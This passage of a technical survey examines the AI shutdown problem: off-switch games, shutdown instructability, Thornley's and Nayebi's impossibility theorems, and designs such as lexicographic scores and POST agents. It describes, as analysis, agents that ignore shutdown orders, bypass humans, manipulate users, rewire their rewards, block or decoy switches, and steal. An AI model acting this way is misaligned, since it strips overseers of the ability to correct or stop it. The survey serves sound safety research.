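Carey drops the assumption that the programmers gave the agent a correct prior and a correct model of the possible reward functions. In Carey's example, the human is equally likely to be one of two types. A risky action is worth 2 to one type and −50 to the other, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the agent thinks the risky action is worth 2 to one type and 54 to the other.

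The faulty agent is still uncertain which type of human it serves, but it prefers the risky action either way. Nothing the human says can change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. A faulty agent meets the vulnerable type 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the human's average payoff across all cases by 2.5. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in every other case, this would not make up for the loss.

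Hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown instruction helps, because the human can order the safe action and then shut the agent down if it takes the risky path, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the agent can reach the risky outcome by a route where nobody can give that instruction, the average becomes negative again, and compensatory rewards don't reliably prevent this.

The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes the agent's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. Carey argues that to be safe in this way, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable.

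### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files and can run it, ask first or do nothing. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

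| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The assistant then bypasses the human half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

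Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. Even so, giving the human more information can make possible a better plan in which the assistant asks less often. In their example, the system version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. When the human sees the full version number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, for an average payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking every time.

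Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. Letting it send the human messages can have the same effect, unless it can send everything it has observed. In these games the human is better off when the assistant asks less, because both sides share one payoff by assumption. An operator who wasn't sure of that assumption might prefer an assistant that always asks, even if it performs somewhat worse. Nayebi later built on this game to design an agent that ranks deference above its task.

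Adding a second agent can also undo deference. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each thinks its own campaign will probably make money and the other's will probably lose money. Either agent would wait for approval if the other were switched off. When both are running, they launch without asking, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the combined value of the two actions is the sum of their separate values.

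### Shutdown instructability

The off-switch game explains why an agent might defer, but it doesn't specify how much deference is enough. Carey and Everitt define a standard called shutdown instructability, which combines obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience extends to any subagents and must hold even when the human would not normally ask for shutdown. Vigilance depends on what the human knows, so an agent may meet the standard with one human but not with another.

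Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral baseline in the definition of caution. The human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

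Obedience and vigilance also protect the human's freedom to change their mind. An agent has both properties if and only if, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that didn't make the human less vigilant, it would still do at least as well as it would by shutting down.

Agents that are uncertain of their goal aim at a slightly different property, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. An agent with this property shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anybody asks. The chatbot in their example could achieve this by manipulating its user, working out what the user really wants, and then doing the opposite of what the user says. This would serve the user well as long as the user didn't simply want to be obeyed.

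Another of their examples shows how an agent with the right goal could come to manipulate people. A person wants one of three things and will say which if the agent leaves them alone. An agent that obeys gets an expected utility of 2/3. An agent that manipulates the person can get slightly more if it correctly predicts how the manipulation will distort the person's answer and corrects for it, but it gets −2/3 if its model of the person is wrong. A goal-uncertain agent picks whichever manipulative strategy its prior favours, while the obedient agent gets 2/3 under either model.

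Under certain conditions, shutdown alignment does require obeying a vigilant human's requests. One condition is that whenever the human asks for shutdown, the agent assigns some probability to shutdown being better. To be aligned in every case, the agent must then stop even if that probability is tiny. An agent that maximises expected utility would carry on if the probability were low enough, as Rob does after hearing "no".

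A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. A shutdown-instructable agent must obey every time, whereas in the off-switch game, needless requests give the robot a reason to bypass the human.

But shutdown instructability is hard to implement. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises any reward function subject to all three requirements. Checking two of them, vigilance and caution, requires knowing the human's true utility function, and designers who knew it could tell the agent to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

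### Deference that fades

A goal-uncertain agent defers because of what it believes, and its beliefs change as it learns. If its prior allows for the human's true preferences, more evidence should bring its beliefs closer to them, and it will have less need to ask. If its prior rules them out, as in Carey's example, it can become just as confident in a wrong answer and also stop asking. Carey and Everitt cite an article on the website Arbital that calls this the "problem of fully updated deference".

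One might reply that an agent needs less correction once it has learned what people want. Neth partly agrees, since Rob can be right to ignore Alice's answer if he has a reasonable prior and good grounds to doubt her. The toddler in the car is a clear case. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because people don't always want an agent to stop on request.

Even an agent that knows the human's utility function exactly may need correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it may lack a crucial fact about the world and choose an action the human knows would be disastrous. Neth adds that a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward function, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a reward function.

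The reply holds for agents whose confidence is justified. But an agent with a sign error in its reward model can be just as confident, and designers include an off switch mainly to guard against such agents. Carey therefore argues for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if the rest of the agent has false beliefs.

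## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Indifferent agents neglect their off switches, and goal-uncertain agents stop deferring once they are confident enough. Several theorems show that some problem of this kind is unavoidable for agents whose preferences meet certain conditions. None proves that a corrigible agent can't exist, because a designer can try to build an agent that violates one of the conditions. Thornley recommends using the theorems to look for a condition that a useful agent could safely violate, because people can be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button only if they are sure that it violates at least one.

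### Preferences about the button

Thornley's three theorems concern a trained agent that can influence its shutdown button. The agent only needs preferences between lotteries and doesn't have to maximise expected utility. A lottery assigns a probability to each trajectory, which is a full sequence of states and actions.

X ≻ Y means the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, X ~ Y means it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y means it either prefers X or is indifferent. An agent may also have a preferential gap between two lotteries, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent. If one lottery is improved slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer the improved one, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

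In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can try to prevent a button press, leave the button alone or try to cause a press. The probability of a press is then f, g or h respectively, with f < g < h, and the three actions have no other effect. A press shuts the agent down at once. Let P be the lottery the agent expects if somebody presses the button, and U the one it expects if nobody does.

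| Premise | In plain words | In symbols | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't affect how the agent ranks X and Y | If X ≿ Y in one set of options, then X ≿ Y in every set | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | Preferences chain together | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | 2, 3 |
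| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and ranks its present actions accordingly | Leaving the button alone = gP + (1 − g)U | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent wants better outcomes to be more likely | For p > q, X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Tampering is neither good nor bad in itself | t ~ t′ if two trajectories differ only in what the agent did about the button | 1 |
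| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes changes nothing | If X ~ Y and p + q = p′ + q′, then pX + qY + rZ ~ p′X + q′Y + rZ | 1 |
| Pareto Indifference | Only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter | t ~ t′ if two trajectories match in both | 3 |
| Patience | The agent gives up e now for ke later, and refuses e more now if it costs le later | ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩ | 3 |

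According to the First Theorem, an agent that satisfies the six premises marked 1 will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers U to P, and reliably try to cause one if it prefers P to U.

By Backward Induction, leaving the button alone is equivalent to the lottery gP + (1 − g)U, and preventing a press is equivalent to fP + (1 − f)U. The two indifference premises and Transitivity ensure that the choice of action doesn't change how good P is or how good U is. Preventing a press therefore only moves probability from P to U, so by Better Chances an agent that prefers U to P prefers to prevent the press.

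The proof doesn't use Completeness, so the theorem can still apply to an agent with preferential gaps. A gap exempts the agent only if it is between U and P.

The most natural premise to reject is indifference to tampering, since designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of a solution. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn a list of specific dislikes instead of a general one, and so might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block it. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an opportunity far bigger than any it met in training.

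### Why ties are rare

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can seldom lack this preference. If an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness and has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers every option it ranks above X to Y, and it prefers Y to every option it ranks below X.

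The proof first uses completeness to rule out gaps in the agent's preferences, so any lack of preference must be indifference. Then, by transitivity, if X⁺ ≻ X and X ~ Y, then X⁺ ≻ Y.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can discover from zero to five facts in either a short trajectory, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Each short trajectory can then tie with at most one long trajectory, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 short–long pairs.

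The theorem doesn't determine the direction of those preferences. If the agent cares only about the number of facts, it prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs and the short one in the other 15, so it would sometimes try to prevent a press and sometimes try to cause one.

A designer could make the agent care about fewer differences, but that would make it less useful. Thornley has since pursued the option of rejecting Completeness. Thornley also notes that an agent with Armstrong's correction term violates Option Set Independence, because the term varies to keep the agent indifferent.

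### Patience and the price of staying on

The First Theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or energy. In reality it takes both, which the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goal, but the Third Theorem casts doubt on whether this loss would be enough to deter the agent. In the theorem, a trajectory is written as a list of the utility at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent gets 6, then 2, and then shuts down.

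Take utilities for which Patience holds, and ask how the agent ranks ⟨i, j⟩ against ⟨i, shutdown⟩. By Completeness there are only three possibilities:

- It prefers ⟨i, j⟩. Since it likes ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ even better, it also prefers that to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. It will give up e now to avoid a later shutdown.
- It prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩. Since it likes ⟨i + e, j − le⟩ less than ⟨i, j⟩, it will give up e now to bring a later shutdown about.
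- It is indifferent. Both conclusions then follow.

An agent that is exactly indifferent between continuing and shutting down is therefore not safe either, because it will give something up for a slightly better way of continuing. Carey's compensated agent did this when it went around the button for a small gain.

In Thornley's example, the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown at the second step if that is the only way to get the 101.

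A more patient agent will give up more to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ would discover ten facts at every step while it stayed on. To avoid a shutdown at the next step, it would give up as many as 10γ/(1 − γ) facts now. That is 10 facts if γ is 0.5, 90 if γ is 0.9 and 990 if γ is 0.99.

The theorem concerns how much an agent would be willing to sacrifice to tamper, and a particular agent may never get the chance to tamper. Designers could also make the agent impatient, but Thornley expects this to make it less useful. He asks whether people can always ensure that tampering requires a greater sacrifice than a useful agent would make. Hudson offers a way to weaken this trade-off by having an agent with a discount factor of zero maximise a forecast of long-run reward.

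### Indifference and sensible bets

Utility indifference aims to produce an agent that won't pay anything to influence the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post from 2023, proves that this aim conflicts with betting sensibly. Let S be an event such as shutdown, and let U now be the utility function that the agent should otherwise pursue. The proof uses two conditions on how the agent ranks any two actions A and B:

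- **Weak indifference.** If E(U | A, S) > E(U | B, S) and E(U | A, not S) > E(U | B, not S), the agent prefers A. If it chose B, it would be accepting less utility in both cases just to change the probability of S.
- **Sane pure bets.** If A and B make S equally likely and E(U | A) > E(U | B), the agent prefers A.

In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist who will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

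| Action | Courier visits | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

NS has a higher expected payoff than NN and leaves the chances of victory the same, so an agent that makes sane pure bets prefers NS to NN. SS has a payoff 0.1 higher than NS whoever wins, so a weakly indifferent agent prefers SS to NS. By the same two arguments, an agent with both properties prefers SN to SS and NN to SN, so its preferences are circular.

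A similar set of four actions exists for every non-constant utility function. The proof assumes nothing about completeness or patience, so a designer has to give up one of the two conditions or accept circular preferences.

A commenter on the post applies the story to shutdown. A Northland victory stands for the agent staying on. Visiting Northland stands for alarming behaviour that will probably get the agent shut down, and betting on Northland stands for starting projects that use a lot of resources and are worthwhile only if the agent stays on.

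An ordinary expected-utility maximiser chooses NS or SN, so it pays the fee of 0.1 and breaks weak indifference. The 2015 indifference agent breaks the other condition. It values each action by what happens if nobody presses the button, so it considers only the Northland column and picks NN, which has a true expected payoff of 0.1. According to the post, this agent would also accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely.

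Sane pure bets is the better condition to weaken, because it requires some behavior that no designer would want. The commenter imagines an AI meant to raise human intelligence, which can either run careful studies with people's cooperation or release a virus that works faster and also makes everyone love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, and the virus produces more utility, so sane pure bets requires the AI to release it. The condition takes into account the probability of a press, but not how the agent brought it about.

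### Correction towards more than one goal

A similar conflict arises when people want to change an agent's goal. Suppose an agent plans over ten steps and gets a reward only for its final state, which can be A, B or C. If it disables the correction mechanism at the first step, it can reach any of them. Otherwise, people will give it a new policy that takes it to the one they choose. The agent is weakly corrigible to a new policy if at least one of its optimal plans allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

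Let the reward R depend only on the ending, and suppose people want to send the agent to A. If it allows the correction, it gets R(A), and if it disables the mechanism, it can get the largest of the three rewards. Strict corrigibility therefore requires

R(A) > max(R(A), R(B), R(C)),

which is impossible. Weak corrigibility requires A to be among the agent's favourite endings already, in which case people hardly needed to correct it. To be weakly corrigible whichever ending people choose, the agent must value all three equally. Every plan is then optimal, and the agent has no goal left to pursue.

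The designers could make the reward depend on whether people corrected the agent. If every corrected ending gets a higher reward than every uncorrected one, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three policies. But if people would leave the agent alone unless it provoked them, the same ranking of endings leads it to provoke them. To behave well in both situations, it would have to prefer correction in only one of them. An expected-utility maximiser can't do this if its utility depends only on the ending, because it then ranks the endings the same way in every situation.

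Compensatory rewards make an agent as corrigible as a fixed ranking allows. They give every corrected ending the same value as the best uncorrected one, so the agent is weakly corrigible to any policy and has no reason to provoke a correction. But the agent is only ever indifferent to being corrected, so a gain of 1 per cent was enough to make Holtman's agent disable its button.

A designer could also reject the fixed ranking and let the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. One such method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with inaction. If inaction would lead to immediate shutdown, disabling the switch changes that ability greatly and so brings a large penalty. This works only in a narrow range of situations, and it protects shutdown better than changes of policy.

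### A single reward and the power to rewrite it

Nayebi's Proposition 1 (2025) has the widest scope of these results. It covers every agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function R, with γ between 0 and 1, in a class of partially observable Markov decision processes. These are MDPs whose state the agent can't fully see. Each problem in the class has three special elements:

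- The action OFF takes the agent to a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0.
- The action REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, where r̄ > 2 · max R(s, a).
- Some states are catastrophic for people, but R gives a positive reward in them.

The proposition concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata across this class.

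Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, r̄ is 3 and γ is 0.9. In the first part of the proof, OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it if continuing is worth more. In the second, REWIRE is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while a plan that earns only ordinary rewards is worth at most 10. The third part adds a state with a reward of r̄/2, or 1.5 per step, that the agent can reach only by going through a catastrophe, so the best plan goes through the catastrophe.

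The argument about REWIRE depends on how the agent judges the future. No outcome can score above the maximum of R when judged by R itself, so r̄ is attractive only to an agent that aims for a high reward signal, such as a hedonistic agent or a standard reinforcement learner.

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing from REWIRE, just as the ignorant and realistic agents gained nothing from the bug in the chess example. If rewiring also uses up a step that earns no reward, either kind of agent does better by refusing.

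The argument about catastrophe does apply to such an agent, because its own reward function values what it would gain through the catastrophe. But this part of the proof shows that an agent with a bad reward function may do terrible things before anyone stops it, which doesn't depend on a button. The 2015 list allowed for this, since its fifth item requires the agent to maximise U_N, which may be a flawed first attempt. Nayebi restates that item as maximising the intended utility function, and the proof shows a violation only under this stricter requirement.

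The argument about OFF is also weaker than it looks. OFF is one of the agent's own actions, and an agent that does not switch itself off unprompted satisfies the third item on the list. The argument shows a violation only if we add a person who presses a button and a way for the agent to interfere. The standard argument for why planners resist shutdown then applies, even to an agent that judges by its current reward function, as long as it foresees the press. The proposition also fixes the reward after OFF at zero, which excludes compensatory rewards by assumption.

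The proposition also doesn't rule out every reward that is a single number. Nayebi's own corrigible design sums five utilities with very different weights into a single number. In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi acknowledges this and says the gaps between the weights let the design avoid the impossibility result. In a summary for a general audience, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi limits the claim to an "unrestricted" scalar reward. Read that way, the proposition is a warning against letting an agent trade safety for task performance.

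The workshop version also adds a penalty for changing the agent's own values. The penalty should deter the agent from rewiring itself if the agent scores the change by its present values. If the agent instead adds up whatever rewards it will receive, a large enough r̄ would outweigh the penalty.

### Why Q-learning escapes

Nayebi points out that Proposition 1 extends to the history-based environments that Orseau and Armstrong use. This is compatible with their proof that an agent in such environments can be safely interruptible, because Nayebi's shutdown is part of the environment, while their override is part of the agent. Orseau and Armstrong's learners leave the override out of their value estimates.

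Q-learning violates Thornley's Backward Induction premise, which requires an agent to predict what it will get after the shutdown button is pressed and to use that prediction when ranking its present actions. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will choose its own next action, so the agent has no separate estimate for a future in which somebody overrides it. It therefore can't prefer being left alone to being overridden, and the First Theorem doesn't apply to it.

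An agent may be useful even without Backward Induction. Thornley doubts this, on the grounds that such an agent wouldn't think even one step ahead. But Q-learning looks ahead through γ · max Q(s′, a′) and leaves out only the overrides. An ignorant planner also looks ahead, and leaves out only the changes to itself.

Q-learning loses this protection if pressing the switch instead moves the agent into a state with no reward. Once the agent has experienced this, its table will contain a low value for that state, and it will avoid the state or disable the switch, as one would expect from the First Theorem.

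The pure-bets theorem also helps explain the drawback of indifference to overrides. A robot that starts a two-hour job half an hour before its nightly interruption is making a losing bet that nobody will stop it. Q-learning has no protection against REWIRE. It computes its targets directly from the rewards it receives, so if it ever tries rewiring, it will learn to value rewiring.

### Do the theorems show that AI will resist shutdown?

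Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but argues that they give little support to the fear that an AI nobody can switch off could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. For that to happen, agents would have to resist a request to stop while their actions were leading to catastrophe, not just sometimes have a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad mainly objects that the First Theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to because the command changes its preference. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's setting, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. This request could change the outcome in two ways.

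One way around the theorem is through the agent's beliefs, as in the off-switch game. Suppose staying on is normally worth 10 to the agent, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 and being off is worth 0. The agent prefers to be off once it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 1 per cent likely, and an urgent request could easily persuade it of that. The other way is through the agent's values. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and tampering with the button after receiving one, so it breaks one of the theorem's premises.

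The change in beliefs doesn't refute the First Theorem, though. If the agent still meets the premises after the request and now prefers P to U, the theorem implies that it will try to cause the press. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids such attempts, but Thorstad's allows them.

A more serious gap in Thorstad's model is that the human moves first, so the agent has no chance to prevent the request, yet Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that the agent not prevent it. An agent that treats a request as useful information has a reason to want to hear it, but one that merely dislikes disobeying could do better by never being asked. A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* similarly argues that such an agent has an interest in making its users believe it is helpful, whether or not it is.

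Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they never met in training. There, an agent can either shut down or move to other states, including recurrent states, which it can return to again and again. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state produces a function that doesn't, provided γ is close enough to 1. Both functions fit the training equally well, because the swap affects only states outside it. Each additional recurrent state provides another function that fits the training but doesn't favour shutdown. So if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits, the chance of getting one that favours shutdown can be made arbitrarily small with enough recurrent states.

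Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. People who have learned not to steal don't need separate training to leave an unattended albino snake alone, and AI models also apply concepts such as theft in new situations. The objection is strong because the assumption implies that training teaches an agent nothing about states it hasn't visited, and today's models clearly do generalize to new states. The objection also applies to counting reward assignments in the example with endings A, B and C. Rewards assigned at random would make the corrected ending the single best one at most a quarter of the time, but developers don't assign rewards at random. However, unwanted habits can also carry over to new situations, including a habit of finishing the task.

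Thorstad is right that these theorems don't show how likely resistance is, since none of them establishes which preferences real systems will have. They matter more to a designer who wants assurance that the switch will work. Thorstad's reply assumes that the agent cares about what people want and believes a catastrophe would be bad, so it gives no assurance about an agent like the one with the sign error in Carey's example.

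*The Veto Variable* also accepts that the argument for resistance requires an agent with a settled goal, and limits its thesis to such agents. It conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals. Paul Christiano has argued instead that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable and self-correcting. According to the paper, no existing result decides between the two views.

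## Which designs avoid the impossibility theorems, and what do they give up?

Nayebi's design gives up the single unrestricted reward, Thornley's gives up complete preferences, and Hudson's gives up ordinary long-term planning. A fourth proposal is an agent that prefers people to switch it off. It keeps all the premises but drops one of the requirements.

### Ranking safety above the task

In each round of Nayebi's model, the agent can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Five scores replace the single reward:

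| Rank | Score | How the agent earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the average change in how well the world serves a range of other goals |
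| 5 | Task | Usefulness to people, between −B and B |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is smaller than the one before. The ranking is meant to be lexicographic, so that a lower score matters only when the higher ones are settled. To achieve this with ordinary numbers, the weights need gaps between them:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

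Here c, which is at most 1, sets how large a side effect must be before it outweighs any possible gain on the task.

Suppose B is 1, c is 0.1 and the weights are 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from +1 to −1, which subtracts 200 from the total. Even if acting let the agent avoid a lie (worth 100) and the largest possible side effect (40), and turned the worst task result into the best (2), it would add only 142. The agent therefore waits for approval, however sure it is of its plan.

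Under Theorem 1, every optimal policy in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then does as well as it can on the task. The proof doesn't depend on what the human knows or how often they make mistakes. An agent in the off-switch game stops deferring once it is confident enough, but the agent in Theorem 1 never does. In the terms of Thornley's First Theorem, it gives up indifference to tampering, because it treats interfering with the switch as bad in itself.

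The agent has to ask before every action, which would make it slow at any job with many small steps. It could also mislead the human by leaving things out, since the truthfulness score covers only what it says.

Adding the scores together creates another weakness. Deference and truthfulness can only be +1 or −1, so breaking either rule always lowers the total sharply, but switch access varies continuously, so a better task result can outweigh a small reduction in it. With the weights above, a plan that made the switch 1 percentage point less reliable would lose 0.6 for switch access and at most 0.4 for caution, while a better task result could gain up to 2. In a single round the agent has only one action to propose, but an agent with many possible plans might find one that makes this trade.

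### Preferences that no gain can outweigh

A strict ranking would rule out these trades. Preferences are Archimedean if a large enough chance of a gain in one respect can always make up for a small enough chance of a loss in another. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI safety requires preferences that are both non-Archimedean and incomplete. They treat shutdown as a special case of a game in which an assistant learns what a person wants. Each option has two parts, one for whether the agent shuts down and one for the task. The rankings of task results and shutdown instructions must not depend on each other. If obeying the instruction also comes first, no task result can outweigh an order to stop, even if a task's value has no limit.

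When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that ranks obedience strictly above its task would abandon the task to make obedience one part in a billion more likely. Almost every action changes that probability slightly, so the task would hardly ever affect the agent's choices. Nayebi's finite weights avoid this problem, but only because they let the agent accept a slightly lower chance of obedience in exchange for better task performance.

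### What happens over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends Nayebi's guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The model defines creating an agent so that every new agent inherits the five scores. It also includes a measure of gradual loss of control, and a corrigible agent may not take an action that raises this measure more than doing nothing would.

The theorem's guarantee covers only agents that hardly look ahead. For each safety rule, the margin by which obeying it outscores violating it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. For the caution rule, that margin is smaller than α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With the weights in the example, γ would have to be below 0.004.

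The bound on the chance of a failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Even at γ = 1/9, ten rounds multiply the bound by more than 380 million, so the agent's errors would have to be tiny for it to be informative. A further guarantee that people will be better off overall requires the agent's worst expected task result to be as good as the best possible one.

The single-round version tolerates errors better, but it still needs accurate scores. With the weights above and a perfect planner, keeping the chance of failure below 5 per cent means learning the total score to within about 0.023, on a scale from −251 to 151. The theorem requires this accuracy in every possible history, not just on average.

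Nayebi suggests ways to measure each score in a language model. For example, deference could be measured by the probability that the model produces a stop signal, and truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy. The measures of truthfulness and caution work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), but Nayebi says agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. The paper supports the design with proofs but no experiments. If one of the learned scores is wrong, the agent will put a mistaken rule above everything else.

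### No preference about when to stop

Benavoli and colleagues want incomplete preferences because people can't rank every pair of options. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead uses them to stop the agent caring about when it shuts down.

One proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but has none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent that prefers X to Y always chooses X, and an agent with no preference between them chooses at random.

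Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so each of its actions gives some probability to every possible length of time before shutdown. The agent therefore chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and it can prefer one such lottery to another, so it need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if you would be equally happy with any flavour of ice cream, you won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.

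Together, these conditions imply Neutrality, which means the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between different trajectory lengths. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip now but becomes much more likely to get a second working step.

| Action | Chance of a second step | Total if it stops after one step | Total if it stops after two | Expected total |
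|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, and allows it, even though its goal is still bad. Thornley calls the approach a third line of defence, for when developers have failed to give an agent the right goals or a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown.

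Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for short trajectories and another for long ones. With a few more conditions, including transitivity, Thornley derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. The agent picks the lottery X with the largest value of

Σ u_l(X_l),

where X_l is what the lottery gives if the trajectory has length l, and the sum runs over all the possible lengths. The probability of each length doesn't appear. Suppose an agent can earn 1 now, or earn nothing now and 3 at the next step if it is still on. The first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

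A Neutrality+ agent behaves as if it can't affect when shutdown comes, although it may know that it can. Armstrong's and Holtman's indifferent agents instead behave as if shutdown will never come. Designers can make a Neutrality+ agent act as if early shutdown is likely by giving more weight to short trajectories. It will then avoid actions whose benefits take too long to arrive.

This agent avoids the First Theorem because it has preferential gaps. Its preferences do become complete over the lotteries it will face in deployment, since these all cover the same trajectory lengths. The gaps matter in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the probabilities of those lengths.

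### Where a neutral agent goes wrong

Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would leave it worse off in some way. In Thornley's example, a paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes building in several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

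A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose it wants to increase a user's bank balance. Honest work earns $1 now and carries a 1 per cent risk of an early shutdown. Theft earns $2 now and carries a 99 per cent risk. If the agent stays on, it earns another $100 either way. The expected total is $100 for work and $3 for theft, but theft earns $1 more for each length of time the agent might run, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That works for mistakes people notice and can reverse, but not for an action that does irreparable harm the first time.

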